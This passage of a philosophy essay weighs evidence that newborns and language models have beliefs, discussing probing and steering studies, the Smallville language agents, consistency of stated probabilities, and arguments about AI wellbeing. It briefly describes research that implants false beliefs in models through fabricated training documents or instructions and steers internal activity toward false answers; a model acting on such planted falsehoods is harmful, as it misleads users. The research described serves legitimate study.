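Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to argument as a sign of genuine belief. But beliefs should also respond to evidence, and a model that kept its view of cakes no matter what anyone told it would look less like a believer. Comparing good arguments with bad ones would be more informative, since a believer should give way to the good ones sooner.

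In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) compared how models process false statements from different sources. For example, they told models that the capital of France is New York, attributing the statement sometimes to the Encyclopaedia Britannica and sometimes to an anonymous Reddit post, and then asked what the capital is. While a model reasoned, they measured how easily they could decode the true and false answers from its internal activity. A positive score means the true answer was dominant.

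| What the model read before the question | Gemma-3 27B | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral remark, such as that New York is a city | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from Reddit | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from the encyclopaedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The internal states of both models moved further towards the false answer when it came from the better source. By amplifying the representation of one answer, the researchers steered the models towards it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

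However, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues use "belief" for a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes anything to be true. The neutral remark lowered both scores even though it is no evidence about the capital of France, so their measure partly reflects which city the text has mentioned. The larger effect of the false claims and the difference between the two sources are better evidence of something like belief.

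A model can also have information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had a small model, gpt-oss-20b, navigate a nine-by-nine grid to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before the model reasoned, probes could detect from its internal activity whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy in situations not used to train them. They could also place the model within one square of its true position 95.5% of the time. But when the model had to move immediately, its moves often did not fit this information. Reasoning first reduced the mismatch by about two-fifths, even though the probes then read the information less accurately. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to walk into it.

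These results come from one small model in one artificial world. The two-year-olds who opened the wrong door to find a ball also failed to use information available to them, and few people would conclude that two-year-olds have no beliefs. The study does show why a successful probe is not enough. Okcu and colleagues also edited the internal activity that the probes could read, and this had little effect on which way the model moved.

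### Do language agents satisfy the theories?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems already have beliefs according to most leading theories of belief. Their best candidates are language agents, which combine a language model with a memory and a procedure for making plans. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent had a written description of its job, relationships and goals, and recorded its observations in a memory file. The language model selected the relevant memories, drew general conclusions from them, and planned the agent's day.

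One agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it had the dispositions of someone who wanted a party and knew who was coming. An interpreter who didn't mention the party would also struggle to explain what these conversations had in common. They think the case is even simpler for a representationalist such as Fodor, because the agent's memory contains English sentences that can be true or false and that affect what it does.

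They acknowledge two exceptions. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief, so on his view an agent without such experiences could be at most a borderline believer. And if beliefs are whatever plays a certain role in the science of the human mind, a system that works very differently from a human brain may not have beliefs.

The argument is strongest for theories concerned with behaviour. Sentences in a file are not enough to show that the agent has representations in its mind, because the sentences may have only the meaning that people give them. To be a belief, a sentence must also guide the agent in the right ways, even if a programmer has filed it under "beliefs". The model that walked into a wall shows that having a sentence available does not guarantee this.

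### Role-play, inconsistency and experience

A language model will speak as a ship's captain or a flat-earther if a user asks it to, so perhaps it only ever plays the part of a believer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a similar worry about fiction. A novelist may work out what each of her characters would do, given what they believe and want. The characters seem to meet many theories' conditions for belief, but they don't believe anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare them to a marionette, which could behave in very complex ways without having a mind, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain it. They suggest that a system has beliefs only if we can explain its behaviour without appealing to someone else's thoughts about that behaviour.

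One objection is that a language agent has no beliefs of its own because something else decides what it does, as a novelist does for a character. No person thinks about each thing the agent does, but the language model inside it could be working out what a resident of Smallville, a simulated town, would do next. If the model has thoughts about the resident, the resident is only a character, but the model is a believer. If the model has no such thoughts, the objection fails. Role-play therefore makes it harder to say who has the beliefs and what they are about, but it doesn't show that there are none.

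Experiments can also help to distinguish role-play from belief. Slocum and colleagues trained some models on false documents and told another, in the instructions at the start of a conversation, that a false claim was true. The instructed model used the claim in its work much as the trained models did. But when they told it to say what it actually believed, or argued with it, it often dropped the claim, as if it had been playing a role. The trained models mostly held on to theirs.

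Another objection is that models contradict themselves when someone rewords a question. Smolin and Wilder found this in weaker models, which often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that didn't mention betting. The effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they examined for it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probabilities models assign to related claims rarely fit together exactly, but that modest adjustments would usually make them consistent; people's probabilities don't fit together exactly either.

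Chalmers has a sensible way to treat the wrong and inconsistent answers that remain. If a model gives the same wrong answer however we word the question, it probably has a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording, it makes different judgements at different times and has no settled belief on that question. Inconsistent answers are therefore evidence that a model lacks particular beliefs, and they would be evidence that it has no beliefs at all only if it gave them on every question.

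The objection that language models lack experience is harder to assess, because nobody knows whether they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories of belief require experience. They argue that if aliens visited us, we could find out that the aliens had beliefs while still unsure whether they were conscious. This is plausible, though some of our confidence might come from assuming, without noticing, that the aliens were conscious. Chalmers suggests that researchers avoid the dispute by speaking of "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. But he accepts that a thermostat has attitudes in this sense, so his proposal leaves open whether models have the kind of beliefs that people have.

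### A newborn and a model on the same marks

| Mark | Newborn | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible use with different goals | Nobody has shown it | Strong models adjust their decisions to the payoffs |
| Combination with other states | Relates amounts of sound to amounts of things seen | Uses a claim in estimates several steps removed from it |
| Response to evidence | Learns when sucking will bring its mother's voice | Gives more weight to a better source |
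| Action | Sucks, cries and turns its head | Writes text or operates tools, but can ignore information it has |
| Report | None | States probabilities that predict its choices |

The model does better on inference and report. Because it learned from human writing, it would use words such as "probably" whether or not it had beliefs, so the words alone are little evidence of belief, and the connection between its words and its choices is stronger evidence. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power they could get from all the other responses together. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that models could often predict, at well above chance, how dominant an answer was in their own internal activity.

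The newborn has a body and needs. Milk relieves its hunger, and it will work to hear its mother's voice without being told to. The models that bet on kidney disease pursued payoffs set by the experimenters, and the points they gained and lost made no difference to them. Employees also pursue goals that others set, but they have their own reasons, such as paying rent. The newborn acts on its own needs, so in this respect it is closer to an ordinary believer than the models are, although we know of far fewer things it can do with its information.

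Newborns and language models have to be compared using different experiments, because newborns can't answer questions and researchers can't measure sucking in a language model. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, gave infants and machines the same test, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, but their infants were 11 months old. The infants watched a simple shape move repeatedly to one of two objects. When the objects swapped places, the infants looked longer if the shape went to the object it hadn't chosen before, as if they had expected it to want the same thing. Of three neural networks trained on thousands of similar videos, one predicted that the shape would return to the same place, and the other two made no clear prediction. The infants' looking times differed significantly in only two of the six tasks.

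Later systems have done better on the benchmark than those networks. Even before the infant results appeared, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, had built a program that scored 99.7% on the task about preferences, where three neural networks scored between 26.3% and 48.3%. But they gave it the position of everything in the scene and built in the assumptions that agents have preferences and tend to act efficiently. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, designed a neural network that set new records on three of the benchmark's five sets of tasks, with improvements of up to 48.9%. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, found that a video-analysis network matched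 infants more closely than earlier networks did, but tended to rely on quirks of its training examples.

These were specialized programs, not general language models. The benchmark measures only how surprising a video is to a system, so even a perfect score would be no better evidence of belief than an infant's longer look. To provide stronger evidence, a program would have to use its expectation for something else, such as reaching the object before the shape does.

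### From beliefs and desires to wellbeing

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini ask whether AI systems have beliefs and desires because the answer may matter morally. On one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want, so if the agent in Smallville wanted a party and the party took place, its life went better. On another, knowledge and achievements are good for whoever has them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example is Voyager, an agent that builds a library of skills for the game Minecraft. Anything with wellbeing can be harmed, so they recommend extreme caution in how we treat such systems, although they do not claim to have proved that any of them has wellbeing.

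Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that consciousness is a general requirement for wellbeing, though many people would say that nothing can go well or badly for a system that feels nothing. They ask us to imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences, and then to give it a single constant experience of a plain white field. This seems to make no difference to whether satisfying its desires is good for it. But the example shows only that an irrelevant experience does not help. Someone could still hold that getting what you want is good for you only if you can feel something about getting it.

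The argument is weaker on desire. Smolin and Wilder's results are evidence about belief, and the experimenters supplied the goals. Similarly, someone wrote the Smallville agent's wish for a party into its description. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves doubt that a language model on its own has desires stable enough to make it an agent. A system could have many beliefs and still not care how anything turned out. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, nothing would be good or bad for such a system.

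What we owe a newborn doesn't depend on this argument. If pain is a kind of feeling, it is bad for a baby whether or not the baby believes anything, and that is reason enough to prevent it. Some philosophers instead explain pleasure and pain through desire, so that a sensation is unpleasant because the person wants it to stop. Together with Davidson's view that creatures without language have no desires, this theory implies that nothing is unpleasant for a newborn. It is much more reasonable to reject one of the two theories than to accept that conclusion.

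The question of beliefs and desires matters more for how we should treat language agents than for how we should treat newborns. Doctors would still have to treat newborns' pain even if experiments showed that newborns have no beliefs at all. But if experiments showed that language agents have no desires, we could no longer argue that they are better off when they get what they want, which is one of the main reasons for thinking that we could wrong them.
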